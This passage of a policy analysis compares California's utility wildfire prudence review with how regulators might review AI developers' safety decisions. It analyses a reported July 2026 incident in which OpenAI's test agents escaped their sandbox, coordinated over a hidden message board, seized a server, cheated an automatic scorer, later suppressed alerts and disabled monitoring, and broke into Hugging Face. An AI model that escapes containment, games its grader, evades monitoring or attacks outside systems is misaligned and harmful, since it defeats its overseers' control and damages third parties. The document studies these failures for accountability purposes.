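4. After the utility has paid nearly all the claims, the commission reviews its conduct. If the utility had a certificate when the fire started, the commission presumes that it acted reasonably until a challenger raises serious doubt. The utility must then prove its case. A utility without a certificate has to prove its case from the start.
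5. The utility repays the fund for any costs the commission disallows. If it has kept its certificate, its repayments over three years cannot exceed 20% of its equity rate base for power lines, roughly the part that shareholders financed. The cap does not apply if the fund's administrator finds "conscious or willful disregard of the rights and safety of others."

Suppose a utility with $20 billion of equity in its power lines starts a fire that costs the fund $10 billion. If the commission disallows either all of the cost or none of it, and the utility owes nothing for other fires, it would repay:

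| Finding | With a certificate | Without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable conduct | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unreasonable conduct | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Conscious or willful disregard | $10 billion | $10 billion |

In this example, the certificate saves an imprudent utility $6 billion. The fund covers that loss, and customers supply about half of the fund's money, so they may pay for part of the damage from a fire that the company could reasonably have prevented.

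The commission can also disallow only part of a cost. AB 1054 requires it to consider factors outside the utility's control that made the damage worse, such as wind and humidity. Under the law, reasonable conduct also covers "a spectrum of possible practices," not just the best one.

The cap is probably worth more to a utility than the presumption. If SDG&E had held a certificate in 2007, challengers could still have pointed to a wire at little more than half the required distance and a line that stayed on for six and a half hours. Either fact would probably have raised serious doubt, and SDG&E would then have had to prove its case, as it had to in 2017. The presumption would help more when challengers have little evidence.

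### The 2025 changes and the Eaton fire

The Eaton fire, one of the wildfires that devastated parts of Los Angeles County in January 2025, may have started from Southern California Edison's equipment, and the claims could exhaust the fund. *SB 254* (2025), a California State Assembly analysis of the bill that extended the system that September, describes investors losing confidence and rating agencies downgrading the utilities.

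SB 254 created a second account of up to $18 billion for later fires, again funded equally by shareholders and customers. Customers will pay their half by continuing an existing charge for another ten years from 2036. The bill also barred the utilities from earning a profit on $6 billion of fire prevention spending, beyond the $5 billion AB 1054 had already excluded.

For fires that started in 2025 before SB 254 took effect, including Eaton, the bill lets a utility borrow money to pay claims if the original fund runs out. Customers repay the loan through their bills, and this can begin before anyone has reviewed the utility's conduct, whereas the review usually comes first. If the commission later disallows some of the cost, shareholders must credit customers with that amount plus interest.

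As of September 2025, investigators had not finished determining what caused the fires, according to the Assembly's analysts. A prudence review of the Eaton fire cannot begin until Edison has settled nearly all of the claims, which could take years. The commission should then have a proposed decision within 12 months, or 18 if it extends the deadline. That would be much faster than the SDG&E case, which took more than two years from application to decision.

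AB 1054's version of prudence review was still untested in September 2025. Only PG&E had drawn on the fund, for the Dixie fire of 2021, and it had not yet applied for a review. So the law's effect on how utilities pay for fires is much clearer than its effect on how the commission judges utilities.

### What does the certificate prove?

Critics say that a utility can earn a certificate with good paperwork, and the regulator's own description partly supports them. According to Energy Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ*, a certificate confirms that a utility has documented certain actions. It does not mean that the utility has taken every possible step to prevent fires, or even that it has fully complied with its own wildfire plan. California has since dropped the word "safety" from the certificate's name. The law provides no way to revoke a certificate during the year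 it lasts.

The timing of compliance reviews makes the problem worse. Under AB 1054, the regulator may take 18 months after a utility files its compliance report to judge whether it followed its plan. A certificate lasts only 12 months, so a utility can get a new one before the regulator has finished checking what it did under the last. In February 2023, for example, Energy Safety found that PG&E had failed to substantially comply with its 2020 plan. California's state auditor had already objected in 2022 that a utility's record of carrying out earlier plans did not affect whether it got a certificate.

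Energy Safety replied to the auditor that using certificates to punish past failures could weaken them as an incentive to invest in safety, and that old findings might not be relevant to plans that were changing quickly. The first point has some merit, because a utility that lost its certificate would pay more to borrow money for safer equipment. But if a utility can keep its certificate after failing to carry out its plan, the certificate is weak evidence that the utility behaved prudently. The commission still has to treat it as enough evidence unless someone raises serious doubt.

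The best defense of the system is that utilities need capital. They borrow constantly to maintain and rebuild their networks, and customers eventually pay the interest. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration estimated that every 1% increase in the utilities' financing costs would add about $5 to a monthly bill. PG&E's bankruptcy shows that the financial danger was real. The commission's independent consumer advocate also supported the fund, arguing that without it customers could end up paying for fires alone.

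These arguments show that the utilities needed some protection, but not that 20% was the right cap. The 2019 law lifts the cap if the fund runs out, and investors were worried that it would. The 2025 ratings downgrades, which came while the cap was in place, are therefore weaker evidence against a cap than they seem.

### An approved framework for AI developers

In an AI version of this system, a regulator would approve each developer's safety framework in advance, which neither California nor New York requires. Approval would apply to a specific version, so a developer could not weaken a promise shortly before a release and then claim credit for following the framework.

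The regulator would issue a certificate once it had evidence that the developer was doing what the framework promised. After an incident or near miss, reviewers would presume that a decision made under the framework was prudent. The developer would lose that presumption if it had departed from the framework. Even if it had not, a challenger could overcome the presumption by raising serious doubt. This would be stricter than California's rule, under which a utility that neglects its plan keeps the presumption until someone raises serious doubt.

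In the invented release decision, suppose the approved framework requires the developer to delay a release if the estimated chance of serious harm exceeds 3%. If the developer releases the model when its estimate is 1%, it keeps the presumption even if harm follows. If it releases the model after the estimate has risen to 6%, it has to justify the decision. If a new kind of test that the framework doesn't cover gives a bad result, the developer hasn't departed from the framework by releasing the model, but a challenger can use the result to raise serious doubt.

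An industry fund that paid people harmed by a model would give reviewers a cost to disallow. If they found the developer imprudent, it would have to repay the fund. Unlike Ball's proposed liability shield, California's certificate doesn't stop victims from suing. After a near miss, the fund would have paid nothing, so reviewers would have no cost to disallow. The regulator would instead need the power to suspend the developer's certificate, a power California's regulator lacks.

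Advance approval would partly address Governor Hochul's complaint about vague duties, because a developer would know before a release what the regulator expected. The regulator would also have to study the company's safety practices while there was still time to change them.

However, approval can go out of date. A wildfire plan covers at least three years, but a new model can make a safety framework obsolete in months. A developer would therefore probably need a new certificate before each major release. An agency that approved a framework might also be reluctant to admit that the framework was inadequate. California reduces this problem by having Energy Safety approve the plans and the commission review the fires, although the two agencies can give utilities conflicting instructions.

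A cap seems harder to justify for AI. If a frontier developer fails, most of its customers can switch to another, so the state has less reason to protect the developer's shareholders. A cap might still help persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme, but it would do little about the harms that worry people most, which no fund could cover.

### Stricter rules mostly came after disasters

Joseph's *Case study* (2023) examined California's wildfire rules to inform safety standards for AI companies. The study was small, based on about 65 hours of work, including interviews with four experts. Joseph concluded that after the danger of catastrophic fires was clear, standards took roughly five to ten years or more to have a meaningful effect on all the utilities. Regulators generally imposed much stricter rules on a company only after its own equipment had caused a disaster.

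After the 2007 fires, SDG&E greatly improved its fire prevention. In 2008 it asked the commission for permission to shut off power in dangerous weather, but the commission refused and did not allow such shutoffs until 2012. The commission later criticized SDG&E for not shutting off a line in 2007. The cases differ because that line had already faulted repeatedly, but a company might reasonably feel that the commission would object whether or not it shut off power.

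PG&E changed much less. In 2012 the commission told it to make a good-faith effort to find out whether it needed a fire prevention plan. PG&E decided it did not need one and submitted a six-page summary of its precautions. In 2015 its equipment started a fire that killed two people, and in October 2017 it started most of the major fires in Northern California. Legislators then made wildfire plans compulsory, but the first were not due until 2019, after the Camp Fire.

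The commission's decision against SDG&E also came too late to serve as a warning, on November 30, 2017, several weeks after the October fires. A ruling in 2010 or 2011 would have shown PG&E's managers that shareholders could bear the cost of neglected lines and trees. Joseph found that liability to fire victims influenced the utilities much more than official penalties did, but even that liability had not been enough to make PG&E careful.

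Waiting for a disaster before creating a regulator also delays effective oversight afterward, because the new regulator has to learn the job. In 2020 California's safety regulator found serious deficiencies in utilities' wildfire plans but approved them on the condition that the utilities improve. It argued that strict standards would have left the utilities without approved plans for years, and so without enforceable promises. A new AI regulator would probably face the same choice with the first safety frameworks it received. If it approved weak ones, it could withhold the presumption of prudence until the developers had fixed them.

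## The test applied: OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

No public body had the job of reviewing OpenAI's decisions when its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. But OpenAI has since published an account, with dates, of the weeks before the attack, and outside investigators and California's attorney general have added to it. This record is good enough to try out most, but not all, of a prudence review.

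### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped the environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part and ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

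Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. An alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day. It told the public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's report.

At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, studied how the agents behaved. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents worked out a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the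 cheating.

### California's case and OpenAI's answer

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

The California Attorney General makes five main accusations against OpenAI, none of which a court has yet tested. The first is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The others are that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, misled people by saying that it tested its models under strict control and with constant oversight, and has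 withheld information from the state. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the material produced under subpoena included "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, after publicly disclosing only 27 such incidents.

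OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that act against the company's instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

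Pusateri is right that other companies have had the problem. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. But this is a weak defense in a prudence review, because a practice can be common and still careless. If OpenAI knew before July that other companies' agents had escaped, it had more reason to expect that its own would. Pusateri's point is a better argument for holding every developer to the same standard.

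### Which decisions are in question

California blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, but a prudence reviewer would need to correctly identify specific decisions. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model. OpenAI never released it, so the reviewer would need to examine decisions about testing and monitoring.

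| When | What OpenAI had on file | What it did | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report does not say | Whether the team told anyone who could act |
| June 27 | Responders had traced an alarm to the hacking test and found agents using an internal server to exchange messages and reach further into the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Whether they knew that agents had taken control of the server the day before, and whether any rule told them when to stop a test |
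| July 5 to 7 | Responders had found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it with fixes, told its manufacturer about the flaw, and resumed testing on July 7 | Who approved the restart, and what else they considered |
| Before July, with no single date | OpenAI had acknowledged in February that its internal monitoring did not run in real time | Concentrated on monitoring the written reasoning of coding agents, rather than of models in research tests | Who chose this, and what wider monitoring would have cost |

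The facts in the middle columns come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the February acknowledgment, which comes from the safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex. Readers can reasonably treat these facts as established, since a company has little reason to invent facts that make it look worse. But it does have reasons to leave things out, and the last column lists most of the questions a reviewer would want to ask.

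The June 27 advice looks very bad in hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing and failing to act on several warning signs. But OpenAI had told these agents to hack things as part of a test, so an alarm about hacking was easy to dismiss, and the responders may have believed that the enclosure was still containing the agents. The advice is harder to defend because the responders had already found agents using the server in ways nobody intended. A reasonable responder might at least have paused that one test until someone had checked the server.

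If the responders made a mistake, managers could still share responsibility for it, as they did for the technician's error at River Bend. A reviewer would ask whether managers had given the on-call staff any instructions about agents that break out of a test.

### Was it reasonable to restart on July 7?

OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on July 7 may be the most useful one to review, because the company had by then found a serious compromise and had time to think. Before restarting them, it removed a shared credential, blocked the routes it knew agents had used, and limited what agents could ask the server to do. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt server failed.

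Agents nevertheless reached the internet again early on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. According to OpenAI, they used a separate, previously unknown flaw. Managers almost certainly could not have foreseen that particular flaw. But agents had found a new flaw in the same server in June, so managers could have expected them to find another, much as the Michigan staff expected Fermi-2's managers to anticipate new safety rules.

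OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or understand the significance of the agents' communication, when they dealt with the compromised server. But the company's responders had identified the message board on June 27, and reading the notes from an alarm ten days earlier seems to take little effort. OpenAI might answer that it handles many alarms and that nothing marked this one as important. Without the incident notes and the figures on other alarms, an outsider cannot tell how good that answer is.

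So some kind of escape looks foreseeable on July 7. It is less clear that the attack itself was foreseeable, let alone "entirely" foreseeable. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorization. But its timeline shows that agents had used strangers' credentials to write to Hugging Face as early as May 26. That fact would greatly strengthen California's case if OpenAI knew it before the restart. If investigators only worked it out afterward, it should count only if a reasonable search of the logs in early July would have revealed it.

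A reviewer would then compare the restart with the alternatives. Turning on all the usual safeguards would have defeated the purpose of the test, which measures what models can do without them. OpenAI could have waited, restarted with fewer agents, done without the shared server, or had a monitor read the agents' reasoning as they worked. It could also have dropped some of the tasks. The test's creators had said that some might be impossible, and OpenAI later found 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI calculated that share after the attack, so a reviewer should not assume that managers knew how much trouble these tasks would cause.

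Nobody has published what a longer pause would have cost. Suppose, for illustration, that it would have cost $2 million and halved the chance of a break-in at another company. If a break-in would do $20 million of damage, the pause was worthwhile if the chance of a break-in without it exceeded 20%. If the damage would be $200 million, a chance above 2% was enough. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint raises the possibility of agents interfering with power grids and hospital systems. A reviewer would have to estimate the damage as OpenAI could have estimated it on July 7, and should not judge the decision more favorably because the agents ended up in five datasets at an AI company and not in a hospital.

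### Evidence that came too late

Several of California's arguments rest on later events. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's discovery, announced in early October, that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Neither can show what managers should have known in July, but both are relevant to whether a court should order changes now, because an order is meant to prevent future harm.

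A reviewer would need to sort the more than 80 incidents by date. An escape that OpenAI knew about in June is evidence about whether the July 7 restart was prudent, but one that happened in September is not. An escape that happened in June but was discovered in September counts only if OpenAI should have found it sooner. The alleged obstruction of the state's investigation is separate from whether the tests were prudent, although a reviewer could hold missing documents against the company.

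OpenAI concedes in its report that, "with the benefit of hindsight," some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A reviewer should give this sentence little weight and look directly at the records from May and June. OpenAI also reports that cheating increased during the training of the models involved. It found this pattern by re-examining old training runs with its latest research methods, so a reviewer would need to know whether the methods available in the spring could have found it too.

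METR and Redwood's investigation is of limited help here because it covers what the agents did and why, not what managers knew. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, a period that begins on the day testing resumed, though *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists dates from June 26. The inquiry was still a serious one. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more data after they complained of gaps. They say the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

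### What had OpenAI promised?

We can't judge whether OpenAI breached its internal policies, as alleged, without seeing those policies as they stood in June and July. OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI could argue that a test is not the "large-scale internal deployment" for which it promises protections. For the deception claim, California needs specific statements from before the attack that OpenAI watched its tests constantly. If California has them, OpenAI's admission that it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning elsewhere could be damaging.

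OpenAI also made promises to the state of California. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 after signing a binding agreement with the company. The agreement includes security commitments and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

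This resembles a utility's bargain more than anything in a voluntary framework does, because OpenAI accepted obligations in exchange for permission to do something it wanted. A reviewer could ask whether the committee ever looked at the research prototype, and whether "each model" includes one that OpenAI never planned to release.

### Which choice led to the harm, and what should follow?

The July 7 restart has the clearest causal link to the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking tests that ran after that date, so without the restart the attack would not have happened when it did. It might still have happened later if OpenAI had restarted with the same design.

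Stopping the test on June 27 would probably have exposed the takeover of the server a week earlier. But OpenAI might then have made the same fixes and restarted, with the same result. The late-May sighting may matter most. OpenAI says the agents that set up the new message board in July had been in training while the earlier board and the internet access existed. If someone had closed off both in May, the model might never have learned this behavior. This is an inference, and testing it would require experiments on a model that OpenAI has restricted access to.

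OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That supports the case for better monitoring, but an alert does not stop an attack by itself. On June 27, the staff let the test continue even though the alarm worked.

The financial penalties fit the case badly. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every person who received a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum, but that would punish deception, not imprudent testing. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations, but the model that did most of the damage was never for sale. A penalty for imprudence would more naturally be based on what OpenAI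 saved by restarting when it did.

The California Attorney General's Office announced the lawsuit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is essentially the utility commission's question of who should pay, but Hugging Face would probably need its own claim to recover all its cleanup costs.

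A court order seems the most useful remedy, provided it is specific enough to enforce. OpenAI has already written some suitable terms. Under its August plan, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. That rule would have directly addressed the June 27 decision. A judge could make it binding and have someone check that staff follow it, while allowing OpenAI to propose a better rule later.

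### What a commission could settle, and what a court could

A prudence commission could have made a separate finding on each decision. It might have excused the on-call staff in June and still found the July 7 restart unreasonable, or accepted the restart and criticized the monitoring. It could have published its reasons even if no agent had ever reached Hugging Face, since the takeover of the server was already a serious near miss. The lawsuit may never produce such findings. A judge normally decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law and can give detailed reasons, but the case may end before then, and the parties could settle without OpenAI admitting anything.

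A commission could also have resolved simple factual disputes. California says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's report, an alarm in its own systems alerted it on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public announcement, and OpenAI was the one to tell Hugging Face whose agents were responsible. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and someone had alerted the FBI. The alarm logs and the messages between the two companies would probably settle this quickly. But OpenAI loses no revenue while it argues over subpoenas, as a utility in a rate case would.

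The court has powers that a commission modeled on utility commissions would lack. It can decide whether OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, a question that a finding of prudence would not settle, and it can order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests. If the case is appealed, judges may also decide whether dangerous AI testing can be a public nuisance. Their ruling would apply to every developer in California, including those that never signed an agreement with the state.

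## Deterrence: how the prospect of review changes decisions, and when it cannot

Penalizing a bad decision does the public more good if it also improves later decisions. The best evidence on whether prudence review does this comes from the electricity industry. Thomas Lyon and John Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, studied 132 electric utilities from 1970 to 1991, a period with more than 50 disallowances worth over $19 billion. Utilities that had costs disallowed invested less afterward. Other utilities in the same state mostly did not cut investment, except those building nuclear plants.

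The comparison with other companies matters because a commission that disallows costs may be punishing bad management, or it may be acting opportunistically, cutting customers' bills at the expense of investors who can no longer take their money back. Blackmon and Zeckhauser's *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* starts from the second possibility, that a regulator can appropriate a utility's irreversible investment. If investors had thought their commission was opportunistic, every utility under it would have had reason to hold back investment, but if they thought it was punishing bad management, a well-run utility had little to fear.

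The results mostly fit the punishment explanation, but the nuclear exception is harder to interpret. Companies with reactors under construction may have feared opportunism because they had the most money at risk, or they may have recognized their own mistakes in the commission's findings.

The study offers some reassurance that penalizing a careless AI developer would not stop careful ones from investing, because careful utilities do not seem to have stopped investing when a commission penalized a careless one. It is weaker evidence that review improves decisions. A penalized utility might invest less because it had already built too much, or because the penalty left it short of money. A regulator of AI developers would also want the other companies to take more care after a penalty, and investment figures don't measure care.

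### When review discourages too much

Burns and colleagues show how a badly designed review could stop a company from building anything. Their hypothetical utility, Consolidated Power, must decide in 1986 how many generating units to have ready in 1996. Each will add $1 billion to the rate base. The best forecast is that customers will need four, but there is a 31% chance they will need fewer and a 31% chance they will need more.

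Suppose the commission agrees in advance that four units are sensible, but later pays only for the units customers turn out to need. The company loses $1 billion if customers need three, but earns no more than the ordinary return on the four it built if they need five.

| Units built | Company's expected loss | Chance of a power shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $382 million | 31% |
| 3 | $73 million | 69% |
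| 2 | $6.4 million | 93% |
| 1 | $0.2 million | 99.4% |
| 0 | Nothing | 99.98% |

The company does best by building nothing, even though Burns and colleagues suggest that it might halve the loss on four units by staggering construction and cancelling early. The commission could also penalize the company for building too little. Investors would then lose money whether the forecast was too high or too low, so they would demand a higher return. If the cost of capital rose from 10% to 11%, each unit would cost customers nearly 14% more a year.

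This result depends on the commission judging outcomes. Under a real prudence test, four units were reasonable in 1986, so the company would recover its money even if customers needed only three. The danger returns if hindsight bias leads commissioners to treat an unlucky forecast as careless.

Even review that uses hindsight may sometimes do less damage than people expect. Lyon (1991), in *Regulation with 20-20 Hindsight*, models a commission that compares a project with what the utility would have spent to supply the power some other way (its avoided costs). In one version of the model, the utility tends to build oversized, risky projects, and review moves it closer to the level of investment that minimizes costs. In another, the commission may have to raise the allowed return so that the utility can expect to break even. If it does, investment stays the same, but the utility stops overpaying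 to avoid uncertainty about construction costs.

New technology is a harder case. Suppose a conventional plant costs $1 billion, while a new design is equally likely to cost $700 million or $1.2 billion. The new design is cheaper on average, at $950 million. But if customers get any savings and the commission disallows everything above $1 billion, the company expects to lose $100 million by choosing the new design. It will build the conventional plant, and customers will pay $50 million more than the new design would have cost on average.

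AI developers could react in the same way to a review that judged their safeguards by results. A new method of monitoring agents might work better on average than the usual one but fail in unfamiliar ways. A developer that expected reviewers to blame it if the new method failed, but excuse it if the usual one did, would copy its competitors. Reviewers could reduce this problem by accepting a well-documented trial of a new safeguard as prudent even if the safeguard failed.

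Utilities can also retaliate. *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1994) models regulation as a repeated game in which the regulator is tempted to underpay for existing plants and the utility can respond by not building the next one. A constitutional commitment to pay an adequate return on prudent investment makes efficient investment sustainable in a wider range of conditions, because neither side then gains by breaking the arrangement. An earlier version, *Regulation Games*, adds that the rate-of-return policies that support efficient investment must still underpay investors in some circumstances, so investors can evidently accept some bad outcomes if they trust the general rule.

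### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The utility in these models has capped profits, a duty to serve and no competitors. A frontier developer keeps whatever it earns from a successful release, so the risk of a loss without a matching gain, which stopped Consolidated Power from building, would rarely stop a developer from releasing a model. The very large profits possible from an early release also make carelessness harder to deter.

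Developers have invested heavily in equipment. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. A regulator that does not set prices cannot take the value of those investments by keeping prices low, but it could try to do so with excessive penalties.

A developer could retaliate against a state's review by withholding a model from that state. Most customers there could switch to a competitor, so one developer's threat would be weaker than a utility's. The threat would be stronger if all the leading developers made it, or if legislators cared more about attracting the industry than about their residents' access to one product.

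Lyon's oversized projects are the closest match to premature AI releases. A utility builds too much when its customers bear part of the risk, and an AI developer may release a system too early when people outside the company bear part of the risk. In both cases, review can shift some of that risk back to the company that makes the decision.

### What a finding would have to cost

A company that cares only about money will take a precaution if skipping it costs more than it saves:

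chance of a finding × penalty > gain from cutting the corner

In the hypothetical release decision, the developer gained $30 million by not delaying to add the safeguard. If there is a one-in-four chance that reviewers will find the decision imprudent, the penalty must exceed $120 million to deter it. With a $100 million penalty, the expected penalty is only $25 million, so the developer would still expect to profit from releasing without the safeguard.

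Current American fines are far too small for this. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, so to reach $120 million it would need to prove 120 violations, each serious enough for the maximum fine. New York's law will allow $3 million for repeat violations. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to AP, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $120 million in less than 16 hours. OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month in the spring of 2026, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*, so it would have needed almost two days to take in $120 million.

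The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover looks more suitable, but it is based on the previous financial year, so it lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. In the same months of 2025 it took in only about $2.6 billion, and 3% of that is $77 million. Even with a strong fourth quarter of 2025 added, the most Anthropic could owe for a violation fined in 2026 would probably be near $120 million, and regulators usually save the maximum for the worst cases. A penalty based on current revenue would avoid this lag.

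A finding could also drive away a developer's customers. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in those nine months, which works out to an average of more than $1.6 billion each. If one of them left because of a published finding of imprudence, the loss would be much larger than any American fine. But customers might not care about a risk that falls on other people, and they might even prefer the developer that released the better model sooner.

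The condition also assumes the company is a single decision-maker. Shareholders pay the penalty, while the manager who insisted on the June release may already have collected a bonus and left. A legislature could require developers to withhold part of senior managers' pay until the review period has ended.

### Verdicts that arrive after the next model

SDG&E waited ten years from the 2007 fires to the commission's decision. For a company that can earn 10% a year on its money, a $311 million penalty in ten years is equivalent to a $120 million penalty today. A regulator could solve this part of the problem by charging interest from the date of the company decision under review.

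Charging interest on a delayed penalty does not guide the decisions a company makes while it waits for the verdict. If a developer releases a major model every four months and a review takes three years, it will have released nine more by the time it and its competitors learn whether the first release was prudent. By then, the verdict may concern a kind of test or safeguard that nobody uses anymore.

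Anthropic warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Ortutay also reports that Dario Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. If Amodei is even roughly right, a review of a release from that month could easily end after the danger had arrived.

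Reviewers could separate the findings from the penalty. They might publish the facts and a preliminary view of the company's decision within three months, since that is mostly what other developers need, and spend longer on the amount the company owes.

### Harm that no company could pay for

Anthropic could easily pay for the $2 billion harm in the invented example. According to Dina, it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30. A small laboratory with a dangerous model might not be able to pay, and nobody could pay for the largest possible harms.

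Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their company. Dina cites reports that Anthropic's stock market listing could value it at up to $2 trillion. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and reduces the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. It would save the world an expected $20 billion, so it is clearly worth buying. But shareholders have only $2 trillion to lose, so it would save them an expected $2 billion, less than it costs. A company that considered only its shareholders would skip the precaution, even if the company were certain to be found responsible after a disaster.

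Anthropic has warned that a catastrophic AI incident may cost more than any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

A regulator can partly avoid this problem by penalizing the developer when it takes the risk. To deter a company from saving $5 billion when the chance of a finding is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion, which Anthropic's cash would cover. But the reviewers would have to act before any disaster and defend an estimate that the chance of one was one in a thousand. If experts disagreed about such chances by a factor of a hundred or more, the developer could easily contest the estimate.

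When harm cannot be undone, a verdict afterward is useful mainly as a warning to others, and it may come too late even for that. If a commission disallows wasteful spending on a power plant, customers end up roughly where they would have been if the managers had done their job. A fine does nothing comparable for people who die in an epidemic, and a developer cannot recall a model once strangers have copied its weights.

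### Rivals that nobody reviews

Unlike the utilities, AI developers make their decisions worrying that a competitor will take their customers during a delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic may delay, restrict or cancel a release if it finds that more testing is needed, and that such choices could affect its competitive position. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

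Competition makes cutting corners more profitable. If the delay in the invented example would also lose the developer $90 million in contracts, the gain from avoiding the delay rises to $120 million, and the penalty must exceed $480 million to deter it. When every serious competitor faces the same review, much of that extra gain disappears, because a rival that rushes to win those contracts runs the same risk of a penalty.

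California and the EU can both apply their laws to a foreign company that offers its models there. It is harder to deter a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download and has no office, customers or money within the regulator's power. If a careful company delays a release and a foreign one immediately publishes an equally dangerous model, review has prevented much less harm than it seems to. To deter such a developer, governments would need an agreement with its home government or some control over the chips and data centers it uses.

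### Reviewing decisions that turned out well

If reviewers wait for serious harm, they are unlikely to find a developer imprudent. The developer that ignored the May test result ran a 6% risk of such harm, so 94 times in 100 nobody would examine its decision. A regulator could raise the chance of a finding of imprudence by investigating near misses and by reviewing a random sample of decisions that seemed to turn out well, much as tax authorities audit some returns that show no sign of cheating.

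To see how much this helps, suppose reviewers recognize an imprudent release four times in five, and the developer still gains $30 million by not delaying.

| Releases reviewed | Chance that the careless developer is found imprudent | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if reviewers also wrongly condemn one careful release in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those followed by serious harm | 4.8% | $625 million | $714 million |
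| Those, plus one in four of the rest | 23.6% | $127 million | $165 million |
| All | 80% | $37.5 million | $50 million |

The last column shows why reviewers' accuracy matters. A developer compares what it expects to pay with and without the safeguard, which in this example still leaves a 3% risk of harm. If reviewers often condemn careful companies too, adding the safeguard saves less money, and the penalty has to be higher to have the same effect. Hindsight bias makes these mistakes more likely when reviewers see only disasters. A sample of uneventful releases gives them something to compare with.

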